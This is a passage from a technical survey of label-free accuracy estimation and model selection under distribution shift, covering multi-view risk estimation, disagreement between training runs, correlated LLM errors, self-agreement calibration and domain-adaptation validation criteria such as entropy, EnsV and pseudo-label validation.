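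Later work changed the statistical model or added information. Platanios, Dubey and Mitchell (2016) developed Bayesian versions, whose estimates were again within a few percent of true accuracy on two datasets. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical constraints between classes. For example, if nothing can be both a city and a fruit, a "city" classifier and a "fruit" classifier that accept the same word cannot both be right. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) addresses weak supervision, in which several imperfect labelling rules replace human labels, and estimates the rules' accuracies in closed form from groups of three rules.

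### Three views of one input

The methods so far compare several classifiers, but Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, estimate the risk of a single model whose input has three parts, called views. A patient's scan, blood test and description of symptoms might be three views. The main assumption is that the views are independent given the label, so once we know whether the patient is ill, the scan provides no further information about the blood test.

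The loss must also separate into contributions from the views:

$$\ell(x,y)=A(x)-\sum_{v=1}^{3}f_v(x_v,y)$$

Here $f_v(x_v,y)$ is the score that the model gives class $y$ from view $v$, and $A(x)$ does not depend on the label. This form covers the log loss of a neural network that processes each view separately, adds the scores and converts the sums to probabilities. Log loss penalises low probability on the correct class, so it measures confidence as well as mistakes.

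Let $\pi_j$ be the share of class $j$ in the target, and let $M_v$ be a table of average scores, whose entry $(M_v)_{ij}$ is the average score for class $i$ among inputs that truly belong to class $j$. The target risk is then

$$R_T=\mathbb E[A(x)]-\sum_j\pi_j\sum_{v=1}^{3}(M_v)_{jj}$$

The developer can compute the average of $A(x)$ directly but has to infer $\pi$ and the tables. Write $h_v$ for the list of scores from view $v$. Independence given the label implies

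$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E[h_v]&=M_v\pi\\ \mathbb E[h_vh_w^\top]&=M_v\,\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,M_w^\top\qquad(v\ne w)\\ \mathbb E[h_1\otimes h_2\otimes h_3]_{abc}&=\sum_j\pi_j(M_1)_{aj}(M_2)_{bj}(M_3)_{cj}\end{aligned}$$

The left-hand sides are moments, meaning averages of the scores and of their products. In the example with three doctors, the shares of 30%, 18% and 10.8% played the same role. The method has four steps:

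1. Estimate the moments from unlabelled target inputs.
2. Find the tables and class shares that reproduce them, using a technique called tensor decomposition.
3. Match each recovered class to a label in the way that gives the lowest risk.
4. Insert the results into the formula for $R_T$.

The third step is necessary because unlabelled data do not show which class has which name. If "0" and "1" swapped meanings in the target, the images would look the same. The method therefore assumes that the model's predictions still agree more with the correct labels than with any rearrangement of them.

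The method allows much larger changes than covariate shift or label shift. The input distribution, the class proportions, the inputs within each class and the probability of a label given the input can all change, and the source and target need not overlap. But the three-view assumption must hold in the target, and each view must help distinguish all the classes. According to Steinhardt and Liang, the number of unlabelled inputs needed grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes in practice, but does not depend on the number of input features.

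Their experiment used handwritten digits. To create an image, they chose a digit, drew three pictures of it at random and took every third pixel from each, which made the three views independent. They trained a model on 10,000 ordinary images and tested it on 10,000 images in which they had dimmed each pixel according to its distance from the centre. The risk estimates stayed accurate as the distortion increased.

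The method can also retrain the model without target labels. Under mild distortion, the retrained model did worse than the original. Under strong distortion, it was far more robust than the original and nearly matched a model trained with labels from the target distribution. The images satisfied the three-view assumption by construction, so these results show that the computation works, but not that real data meet the assumption.

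In real data, views often share causes other than the label. Advanced disease may affect the scan, blood test and symptoms more than early disease does, so the views remain related even among ill patients. Steinhardt and Liang extend the method to such cases, provided that the views are independent within finer classes, such as "early" and "advanced", and the model's scores can be extended to separate those classes. They leave open how to estimate risk when the views are only approximately independent.

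Liang (2017) presented unsupervised risk estimation as a new kind of specification for machine learning, in which a system estimates a model's accuracy from unlabelled examples. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had proposed research on such estimates for systems that face unfamiliar inputs.

### Disagreement between two training runs

Two neural networks with the same architecture and training data give somewhat different predictions because training involves random choices. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate at which two such networks disagree is often close to their test error. The table shows averages for networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on images from the same distribution.

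| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

This match between disagreement and error is surprising because the bounds given earlier would allow any disagreement rate from 0% to twice the error. It also conflicts with the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose two runs of a two-class model have equal error rates and disagree on 18% of target inputs. If their errors are independent, each run has an error rate of 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If error equals disagreement, each has an error rate of 18%. We cannot tell which figure is right from the disagreement rate alone.

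Jiang and colleagues prove that, on average over training runs, a network's error rate equals the rate at which two runs disagree, if the runs together are calibrated. Calibration here means that the share of runs predicting a class matches how often that class is correct. For example, among inputs for which 80% of runs predict class A, 80% belong to class A.

In a two-class problem, two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% on the inputs where 80% of runs predict A and 20% predict B. If the runs are calibrated, 80% of these inputs belong to A, and 20% of runs are wrong on each of them. The other 20% belong to B, and 80% of runs are wrong on each of those. The average error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The disagreement rate and the average error are equal for every other split between A and B too.

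In the example with 18% disagreement, independent errors would violate this condition. If every run had a 10% chance of being wrong on each input, about 90% of the runs would predict the correct class each time. Their combined confidence would be 90%, but their majority prediction would always be right.

Disagreement also tracked small differences in test error between hyperparameter settings. Jiang and colleagues report rank correlations between disagreement and test error that were generally above 0.85 across networks with different widths, depths and batch sizes. Part of this correlation came from the difference between networks trained with and without artificially altered images, and within either group it was about 0.6. These correlations were measured on test data without a shift, and the method requires a second training run for every setting.

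They also tested it under shift, on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For pretrained networks, disagreement was close to error on all but three source–target pairs: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

### Checking the calibration condition

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The disagreement rate is the error the runs would have if their combined confidence were correct. A developer needs target labels to check whether that confidence is correct on the target, and could use the same labels to measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the final version of their paper.

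Kirsch and Gal found evidence against assuming that calibration carries over from the source. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10. On both datasets, it also worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more.

The objection applies to the explanation more than to the observed pattern. In the same experiment, test error rose almost in proportion to disagreement, and the gap between them levelled off even as calibration worsened. Calibration error sets only a loose upper limit on that gap. In runs that differed only in the order of the images, calibration error was about 10 points, while test error and disagreement differed by only 3.3 points. Disagreement may therefore be informative even when the calibration condition fails, but Kirsch and Gal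 offer no rule for predicting when it will be.

Larger tests show that it can fail badly. Garg and colleagues included it in their comparison of accuracy estimators. The table gives the average absolute error of each estimate in percentage points. The two confidence methods use temperature scaling.

| Target | Disagreement between two runs | Average confidence | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
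| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 4.77 | 6.89 | 2.85 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.23 | 6.02 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.87 | 2.38 | 1.59 |
| MNIST digits, other digit collections | 24.42 | 14.81 | 3.50 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 23.53 | 26.11 | 11.39 |

On a collection of online comments, the estimate from disagreement was off by 16.65 points and the estimate from average confidence by 11.03. For both text tasks, the models were fine-tuned from a pretrained language model, so the two runs may have shared many mistakes, as versions of one foundation model did in the agreement-on-the-line research.

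Models that all rely on the same spurious feature would have the same effect. In the earlier example with cows and camels, runs that classify by background would all label a cow on sand as a camel. Choosing the setting with the least disagreement could therefore favour one that reliably learns the wrong feature.

### Shared errors among large language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from different companies make independent errors. Using more than 350 language models, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

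| Set of models | Same wrong answer, average over pairs | Expected from random guessing among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on the HELM leaderboard | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Replacing weak models with stronger ones may therefore make the independence assumption less accurate. The measure covers only questions that both models got wrong, and some wrong options may be more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement on an answer weaker evidence that the answer is correct.

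Shared errors also matter when a developer uses a strong model's answers in place of missing labels. Suppose this judge is right on 90% of questions. Model 1 is right on 80%, all of which the judge also gets right, and it repeats the judge's wrong answers on the 10% that the judge gets wrong. Model 2 is right on 90%, made up of 85% that the judge also gets right and 5% that the judge gets wrong, and it never repeats the judge's wrong answers.

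| | True accuracy | Accuracy according to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 90% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 85% |

The judge ranks the models in the wrong order. Kim and colleagues found the same two biases in real comparisons, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated more accurate ones. They recommend using labelled data to correct the estimates for each pair of judge and model.

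Models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers may have been in the training data. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, a range the paper takes from earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every forecaster's error on a question depends on the same unpredictable outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The 0.77 correlation is therefore good evidence against treating the three models as independent, but it overstates how far they share avoidable mistakes.

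### Agreement between a model's own answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, use this variation to estimate a model's confidence without labels. They draw two answers to each of a few hundred unlabelled questions and record whether the answers match. They then train a small predictor to estimate from the model's internal state how likely a match is, and recalibrate it on further pairs of answers. After that, the method requires only one answer to each new question.

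One pair of answers reveals little about a particular question, but comparing pairs across many questions shows how often the model gives the same answer twice at each level of the predictor's score. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.3 percentage points with this method, 19.7 points with the probabilities that the models assign to their own words, and 5.1 points with a version trained on correctness labels.

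Those results are for new questions from the same distribution. Zollo and colleagues also trained the predictor on one set of questions and used it on another:

| Average calibration error, in percentage points | New languages | Another maths dataset | Another question-answering dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 13.5 | 10.1 | 29.0 |
| Predictor trained on pairs of answers | 7.6 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
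| Agreement among 100 answers to each new question | 4.5 | 3.5 | 14.1 |

The predictor did better than word probabilities under each kind of shift, though only slightly on maths. A simpler version that only recalibrates the word probabilities did worse than the original probabilities when the maths dataset changed (14.0 points against 10.1).

Zollo and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled questions, the stated confidence matches the rate at which the model repeats its answers. This guarantee does not hold under shift. Since the method needs no labels, a developer who has unlabelled target questions can avoid the problem by collecting the pairs of answers on those questions.

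Drawing more answers measures a model's consistency more precisely, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer still gets a confidence of 100%. Even without a shift, confidence based on agreement among 100 answers had an average calibration error of 3.7 points on maths and 14.4 points on question answering.

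## How do criteria for tuning adaptation methods work, and how do they fail?

Most criteria for tuning adaptation methods score a model's target predictions on properties such as confidence, how evenly they cover the classes, or how tightly they cluster. A model can do well on any of these and still be wrong, and training on the target inputs may already have pushed it towards the property being scored. Some other criteria compare each candidate with an average of all the candidates, which works only if the candidates do not share the same mistakes. Others use source labels to check or create target labels, which works only if source and target are related in a particular way.

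### When training has already optimised the criterion

The candidates in unsupervised domain adaptation have learned from the target inputs before anyone compares them. An adaptation method typically minimises

$$L(\theta)+\beta A(\theta)$$

where $L$ is the loss on labelled source data, $A$ is a loss on unlabelled target data and $\beta$ is the weight that the developer has to choose. Suppose $A$ is the average entropy of the target predictions, which is low when they are confident, and the developer also chooses $\beta$ by entropy. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the best parameters for two weights $\beta_1<\beta_2$. Each is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

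$$\begin{aligned}L(\theta_1)+\beta_1A(\theta_1)&\le L(\theta_2)+\beta_1A(\theta_2)\\L(\theta_2)+\beta_2A(\theta_2)&\le L(\theta_1)+\beta_2A(\theta_1)\end{aligned}$$

Adding the two lines gives $A(\theta_2)\le A(\theta_1)$, so the larger weight never gets a worse score, whatever the target labels are. The source loss moves in the opposite direction, so selecting by it favours a weight of zero. The best weight for the target may lie anywhere between these extremes.

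Real training does not find the exact minimum, and the criterion seldom matches the training loss exactly, but the problem can still be severe. Batch nuclear-norm maximisation is an adaptation method that makes target predictions confident and varied. In *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024) tuned its weight for a network adapted from photographs to sketches. Selecting by either entropy or mutual information, which measure much the same properties that the method promotes, gave the worst candidate, with 28.2% target accuracy compared with 55.2% for the best.

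### Reverse validation

Reverse validation tests a model's target predictions by using them to learn the source task, for which labels exist. Zhong, Fan and colleagues (2010), in *Cross Validation Framework to Choose Amongst Models and Datasets for Transfer Learning*, proposed it alongside importance weights, to measure how well a model captures the target's label probabilities. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) sets out the procedure for one choice of hyperparameters:

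1. Cut the labelled source data and the unlabelled target data into $k$ parts each.
2. Leave out part $i$ of both, and train a forward model on the rest in the usual way.
3. Label the remaining target inputs with the forward model's predictions.
4. Train a reverse model with the same algorithm. The pseudo-labelled target inputs now serve as the source, and the source inputs, without their labels, serve as the target.
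5. Measure the reverse model's error on the labelled source examples in part $i$, and average over all $k$ parts.

If $S_i$ is the left-out source part and $h_i^r$ the reverse model, the score is

$$\hat R_{\text{rev}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\frac1{|S_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S_i}\mathbf 1\big[h_i^r(x)\ne y\big]$$

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) points out that the second model doubles the training time and has no use afterward. The method also compares only whole training runs, so the developer needs another criterion to choose a checkpoint within a run. According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation*, a later version works better because it starts the reverse model from the forward model's weights and stops training early.

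The method assumes that a better forward model leads to a better reverse model. Tran, Sohn and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Adapt 'Em All*, found the opposite on photographs of office objects:

| Labels used to train the reverse model | Accuracy of those labels on the target | Reverse model's accuracy on the source |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the weaker forward model | 72.3% | 66.2% |
| Predictions of the stronger forward model | 77.4% | 58.6% |
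| True target labels | 100% | 46.4% |

They trained the reverse models without an adaptation step, so this tests a simplified version. They suggest that some noise in the labels helps networks generalise. Another possible reason is that a forward model's mistakes carry information, absent from the true target labels, about the rule it learned on the source, so a reverse model that imitates those mistakes recovers some of that rule.

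Reverse validation can also miss a complete failure. In the earlier example where matching the domains swapped the two classes, the forward model labels every target input wrongly. If the reverse model learns the same matching, it swaps the classes back, so the reverse error on the source is 0%.

Reverse validation has a third problem when the target lacks some of the source's classes. If the source has ten equally common digits and the target has only seven, a perfect forward model never predicts the other three. The reverse model then has no examples of them and misclassifies at least 30% of the source. A worse forward model that puts some target images in the missing classes may get a better score. Hu, Luo and colleagues note that reverse validation depends on symmetry between the domains, although they found it the most reliable of eight existing criteria when both domains had the same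 classes.

Tran and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. It classifies each labelled source image by the predicted labels of its five nearest target images in the forward model's feature space. They tested it on 12 systems that learned car models from web photographs and had to recognise them in surveillance images. The versions it selected were on average 1.9 percentage points less accurate than those selected with about five labelled target images per class, and 4.7 points less accurate in the worst case.

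### Entropy

The remaining criteria in common use need only the target predictions. Let $P_{ic}$ be the probability that a model gives class $c$ for target input $i$, with $m$ inputs and $K$ classes. The average entropy is

$$H=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{c=1}^K P_{ic}\log P_{ic}$$

and the developer picks the candidate with the lowest value. The assumption is that boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. A good model then has few target inputs near a boundary and is confident about nearly all of them.

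Entropy is zero for any fully confident model, including one that puts every input in the same class. *Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) shows a less extreme failure with points on a plane. The source has two classes, and all the target points belong to one of them. Adversarial training, which makes source and target features look alike, spreads the target points over both classes because the source has both. The adapted model confidently misclassifies many of them, so it does worse than the unadapted model despite having lower entropy.

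### Mutual information

Mutual information adds a reward for using all the classes:

$$M=-\sum_{c=1}^K\bar p_c\log\bar p_c-H,\qquad \bar p_c=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mP_{ic}$$

The first term, the entropy of the average prediction, is largest when the model assigns equal probability to every class overall. The highest possible score, $\log K$ for $K$ classes, therefore goes to confident predictions spread evenly over the classes. A model that puts every example in one class scores zero, which fixes the worst failure of using entropy alone. But the criterion now relies on the target classes being about equally common. If they are not, it penalises a model for predicting the correct class proportions.

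### Soft neighbourhood density

Saito and colleagues wanted a criterion that would notice when adaptation breaks up groups of similar target inputs. They assume that inputs which lie close together belong to the same class, so a well-adapted model should keep them together. Soft neighbourhood density takes three steps:

1. Scale each input's list of class probabilities to length 1, giving $f_i$, and compute the similarity $f_i\cdot f_j$ for every pair of inputs.
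2. Turn each input's similarities to the others into a probability distribution that puts nearly all its weight on close neighbours.
3. Average the entropy of these distributions, and choose the candidate with the highest value.

$$Q_{ij}=\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot f_j/\tau)}{\sum_{l\ne i}\exp(f_i\cdot f_l/\tau)},\qquad D=-\frac1m\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}Q_{ij}\log Q_{ij}$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.05 in all the experiments. High entropy is good here because it means an input has many equally close neighbours. If an input has 99 identical neighbours and all others are far away, its entropy is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

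Larger clusters score higher, whether or not they contain a single class. Saito and colleagues warn that the score becomes very large when a model gives the same output for every target input, and they advise checking that the model has learned the source well. That check excludes a model that has learned nothing, but not one that classifies the source correctly and still gives the same output for every target input.

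Partial collapse also raises the score. Suppose 1,000 target inputs fall into ten equal classes. A perfect, fully confident model scores 4.60. A model that merges two of the classes is wrong on 10% of inputs but scores 4.73, because 200 of the inputs now have 199 close neighbours each instead of 99.

The next table applies the three criteria to a target of 1,000 inputs, 90% from one class and 10% from another. All logarithms are natural.

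| Model | True error | Entropy (lower is better) | Mutual information (higher is better) | Soft neighbourhood density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, 100% confident | 0% | 0 | 0.33 | 6.58 |
| Always right, 90% confident | 0% | 0.33 | 0.15 | 6.58 |
| Puts half the inputs in each class, 100% confident | 40% | 0 | 0.69 | 6.21 |
| Puts every input in the rare class, 100% confident | 90% | 0 | 0 | 6.91 |

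Entropy gives the three fully confident models the same score and ranks a perfectly accurate but less confident model last. Mutual information selects the model with 40% error, and soft neighbourhood density selects the one with 90% error.

### Other scores computed from target predictions

The nuclear norm, which an earlier section described as a measure of confidence and spread, can also serve for tuning. It shares mutual information's preference for balanced classes. A related score, Corr-C, measures how close the matrix $P^\top P$ is to a multiple of the identity matrix:

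$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P^\top P)}{\lVert P^\top P\rVert_F}$$

Corr-C equals 1 when every input gets the same prediction and $\sqrt K$ when predictions are fully confident and balanced, which implies that higher values are better. Hu, Luo and colleagues write the opposite, that lower values indicate a better model. If their experiments also treated lower values as better, this would help explain why Corr-C chose the worst candidate in 80 of 131 tasks.

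Clustering criteria use a network's internal features. One kind groups the target features with a standard clustering algorithm and measures how well the groups match the predicted classes. The Hopkins statistic instead tests whether the features form clusters at all, by comparing distances between them with distances from random points. Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, point out that this statistic can stay high when all inputs form a single cluster, or when a class boundary cuts through a dense cluster. Their Transfer Score therefore adds mutual information and a term for how evenly the final layer divides the feature space. Both additions again favour balanced classes. Musgrave and colleagues describe a criterion that uses linear regression to combine five signals, including two clustering scores, but fitting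 the regression requires another adaptation task with labelled target data.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, object that these criteria score predictions on the same inputs that the candidates trained on. Their method, MixVal, creates new inputs by blending pairs of target images:

$$x_{\text{mix}}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad y_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\hat y_i+(1-\lambda)\hat y_j$$

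Here $\hat y_i$ and $\hat y_j$ are the candidate's predicted classes for the two images. The score is the share of blends for which the candidate's prediction matches the blended label. Pairs with the same predicted class test whether the candidate's predictions are consistent between similar images, while pairs with different predicted classes test whether the decision boundary lies well away from both images. MixVal ranks the candidates on each type of pair and averages the two ranks.

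The blends are new, but their labels come from the model being tested, so a model that assigns every input to the same class gets a perfect score on the first type of pair and has no pairs of the second type.

All the scores computed from target predictions alone also share a weakness, since none of them depends on which output represents which class. Swapping the outputs of a two-class model with 10% error raises its error to 90%, but leaves entropy, mutual information, soft neighbourhood density, the nuclear norm and MixVal unchanged. Source labels usually rule out such a swap on the source, but not on the target.

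### Ensemble-based validation

The criteria so far score each candidate separately. Hu, Luo and colleagues propose comparing each one with the average of the whole pool, in a method called EnsV:

1. For every target input, average the class probabilities of all $n$ candidates.
2. Take the class with the highest average probability as a stand-in for the missing label.
3. Choose the candidate whose predictions match these stand-ins most often.

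This requires no extra training and no source data. It also comes with a proof about log loss, which is $-\log p_y$ when a model gives probability $p_y$ to the correct class $y$. Because $-\log$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

$$-\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^np_y^{(j)}\Big)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n-\log p_y^{(j)}\;\le\;\max_j\big(-\log p_y^{(j)}\big)$$

The inequalities are strict if the candidates give the correct class different probabilities, so the averaged prediction then has a lower log loss than the worst candidate. Hu, Luo and colleagues conclude that EnsV is "theoretically and empirically certified to avoid the worst-case selection", but the theoretical part of that conclusion does not follow.

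The proof is limited to log loss and doesn't cover error. Suppose three two-class models make predictions on three inputs, always with 90% confidence, and each model is right on a different input. Each model then has an error of 67% and a log loss of 1.57. Averaging their predictions lowers the log loss to 1.00 but raises the error to 100%, because two of the three models are wrong on every input and outweigh the one that is right.

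The more serious gap is that the proof covers only the averaged prediction. EnsV uses that average to choose the candidate that agrees with it most, and the proof does not establish which candidate that will be. Suppose models B and C make the same predictions, model A differs from them, and all three are 90% confident in one of two classes. The average then favors the class that B and C predict, so EnsV chooses one of them even if A is more accurate.

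| Share of target inputs | Model A | Models B and C | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | right | right | right |
| 35% | right | wrong | wrong |
| 5% | wrong | right | right |
| 5% | wrong | wrong | wrong |

B and C outvote A wherever they disagree with it, so they agree with the averaged prediction 100% of the time, while A agrees with it 60% of the time. EnsV therefore selects B or C, which have an error of 40%, although A's error is 10%. The proposition still holds, because the averaged prediction has a log loss of 0.55, compared with 0.98 for B and C. Small differences in confidence between B and C would make them distinct models without changing the result.

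With only two candidates and two classes, the averaged prediction matches that of the more confident model on each input where they disagree. If one model always assigns 99% probability to its predicted class and the other always assigns 80%, EnsV selects the first, regardless of which is more accurate.

The empirical half of the claim is stronger. EnsV never chose the worst candidate in 172 tasks. Most tasks had a pool of seven models that differed in one hyperparameter, and the poor ones apparently did not share enough mistakes to outvote the rest. Hu, Luo and colleagues also built up a pool from the best of 28 candidates by adding the others in order of decreasing accuracy, and the selected model stayed above the pool's median throughout. They acknowledge that the method can be misled by a pool made up mostly of poor models, or by a pool of one good model and one poor one. The risk depends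 on how similar the poor models' mistakes are, which the developer cannot measure without labels.

### Pseudo-label validation

Pseudo-label validation also puts stand-ins in place of the missing labels, but they come from a separate model that had no part in training the candidates. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, analysed the idea for regression with squared loss. Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, extend it to classification and counts. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) presents it as a general criterion for any adaptation method. Weill and Wang's procedure is:

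1. Split the labelled source data at random into two halves.
2. Train the candidates on the first half.
3. Train another model, called the imputation model, on the second half.
4. Use the imputation model to give each target input $x_i$ a probability $\tilde y_i$ of belonging to class 1.
5. Choose the candidate with the lowest average log loss against these probabilities.

If a candidate gives input $x_i$ a probability $p_i$, its score with two classes is

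$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big[-\tilde y_i\log p_i-(1-\tilde y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

The pseudo-labels have to remain probabilities. Suppose 70% of target inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1, and lower scores are better. With $\tilde y=0.7$, a candidate that predicts 70% scores 0.61 and one that predicts 99% scores 1.39, so the calibrated candidate is selected. If the developer rounds the pseudo-label up to 1, the scores become 0.36 and 0.01, and the overconfident candidate is selected.

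### Why bias matters more than variance

The imputation model makes mistakes, and the method works only if they do not upset the comparison between candidates. Squared loss shows most simply when this is so. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\tilde f$ the imputation model, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ two candidates. Averaged over the target inputs,

$$\overline{(f_1-\tilde f)^2-(f_2-\tilde f)^2}=\overline{(f_1-f^*)^2-(f_2-f^*)^2}-2\,\overline{(f_1-f_2)(\tilde f-f^*)}$$

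The left side is the difference the developer measures, and the first term on the right is the true difference. The last term is the distortion, which is small if the imputation model's errors are unrelated to the differences between the candidates. Random errors that vary from input to input largely cancel in this average, but a systematic error, such as a curve that the imputation model flattens everywhere, does not.

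Weill and Wang turn this into an oracle inequality, which compares the selected model with the one that someone who knew the true function would select. Let $\mathcal E(f)$ be a candidate's excess log loss on the target inputs, meaning its loss above that of the true probabilities. Apart from a smaller term that comes from the curvature of the loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathcal E(\hat f)\;\le\;(1+\epsilon)\min_{j\le n}\mathcal E(f_j)+C\Big(1+\frac1\epsilon\Big)\left[\frac{\sigma^2\log^2(n/\delta)}{m}+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^mb_i^2\right]$$

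for any $\epsilon>0$. There are $n$ candidates and $m$ target inputs, $b_i$ is the imputation model's bias at input $i$, $\sigma$ measures its random error, and $C$ depends on the loss.

With 10 candidates, 10,000 target inputs and $\delta$ = 5%, the first term in the square brackets is about 0.00025 if the random errors are independent and $\sigma$ is 0.3. If the model instead has a bias of 0.3 at every input, the second term is 0.09, about 350 times as large. In practice, all the pseudo-labels come from one fitted model, so their random errors are partly correlated and $\sigma$ is larger than it would be if they were independent. A random error that was the same at every input would do as much harm as bias.

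The practical advice is to fit the imputation model more closely than one would for prediction, which reduces bias at the cost of variance. Weill and Wang do this with the smallest penalty on complexity in their grid. They varied the penalty in a simulation with 16,000 source examples:

| Penalty on the imputation model | Excess log loss of the selected model |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.012 |
| 0.00001 | 0.011 |
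| 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.114 |

### What pseudo-label validation assumes

The oracle inequality treats the candidates and the target inputs as fixed, and the only randomness is in the imputation model. The candidates can therefore be trained on those target inputs, provided their training does not use the half of the source labels reserved for the imputation model. This avoids the problem with entropy, where training can improve the score directly.

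The imputation model must be right about the target on average. Weill and Wang's guarantees hold under covariate shift if there is overlap and the models can represent the true function. They do not require importance weights, but a large shift still reduces precision. In the two-group example, neither group is more than 3.5 times as common in the target as in the source, so in their analysis 1,000 source labels are as informative as at least 286 target labels.

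If the label probabilities change, the pseudo-labels are biased, and the criterion can penalise successful adaptation. Suppose the imputation model is wrong on 30% of target inputs because it was trained only on source data. A candidate that has hardly adapted makes the same mistakes, so it agrees with the imputation model on every input and scores better than a candidate that has corrected all the mistakes and therefore disagrees on 30% of inputs.

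The method did well in a test that met its main assumption. Weill and Wang took 900 raisins of two varieties and created a covariate shift by sampling on one measurement. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

| How the model was selected | Average target log loss |
|---|---|
| Source validation | 0.502 |
| Weighted cross-validation, weights from KLIEP | 0.478 |
| Weighted cross-validation, weights from kernel mean matching | 0.469 |
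| Pseudo-label validation | 0.428 |
| Target labels | 0.373 |

Another experiment tested pseudo-label validation on the tumour images of Camelyon17, where differences between hospitals probably affect more than the inputs. The task was to decide when to stop training a large pretrained network. Over three training runs, the checkpoints chosen by source validation had an average target log loss of 2.09, compared with 0.82 for pseudo-label validation and 0.43 for selection with target labels. Pseudo-label validation found the best checkpoint in one run, but in another it chose the checkpoint from the 13th pass through the data when the one from the second pass was best. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, so part of the gain over source validation may come from avoiding overconfident late checkpoints. These figures also do not show how many more tumours the selected models would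 classify correctly.

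## How well does label-free selection do in large comparisons?

In large tests, no label-free criterion reliably matches selection with target labels. The best criterion in each study has given accuracy from less than one percentage point to about 14 points lower than selection with labels, and some well-known criteria have chosen models that do no better than guessing. The best criterion differs between studies, mainly because they compare different pools of candidates.

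### Measuring how well a criterion selects

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the candidates, one by the criterion's score and one by true target accuracy. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A high value doesn't guarantee a good choice, because the developer uses only the candidate with the best score. Suppose a criterion orders $n$ candidates perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is then

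$$1-\frac{6}{n+1}$$

which is 0.994 for 1,000 candidates, although the developer ends up with the worst of them.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives a real example, in which models adapt from ordinary photographs to artworks. The rank correlation between entropy and target accuracy was 0.845. But checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same entropy score, so choosing by entropy could easily have led to a poor one. The study therefore weights each candidate by

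$$w_i=\max\left(\frac{s_i}{n},\frac{a_i}{n}\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ and $a_i$ are its ranks by score and by accuracy, counted from the bottom. A candidate at the top of either ordering has a weight of 1, and one in the middle of both has a weight of 0.25. The weighted correlation in the entropy example is only 0.247.

Weighting helps when many high-scoring candidates are poor, but a single poor candidate at the top of a large pool barely lowers the weighted correlation. In the example with 1,000 candidates, it is still 0.98.

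A more direct measure is the accuracy lost against oracle selection, which is the best candidate's target accuracy minus the chosen candidate's. A loss of two points is small if the candidates range from 40% to 70%, but it is the largest possible loss if they range from 68% to 70%. It therefore helps to know how often a criterion chooses the worst candidate. With seven candidates, a random choice picks the worst one 14% of the time.

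### Large pools with many poor models

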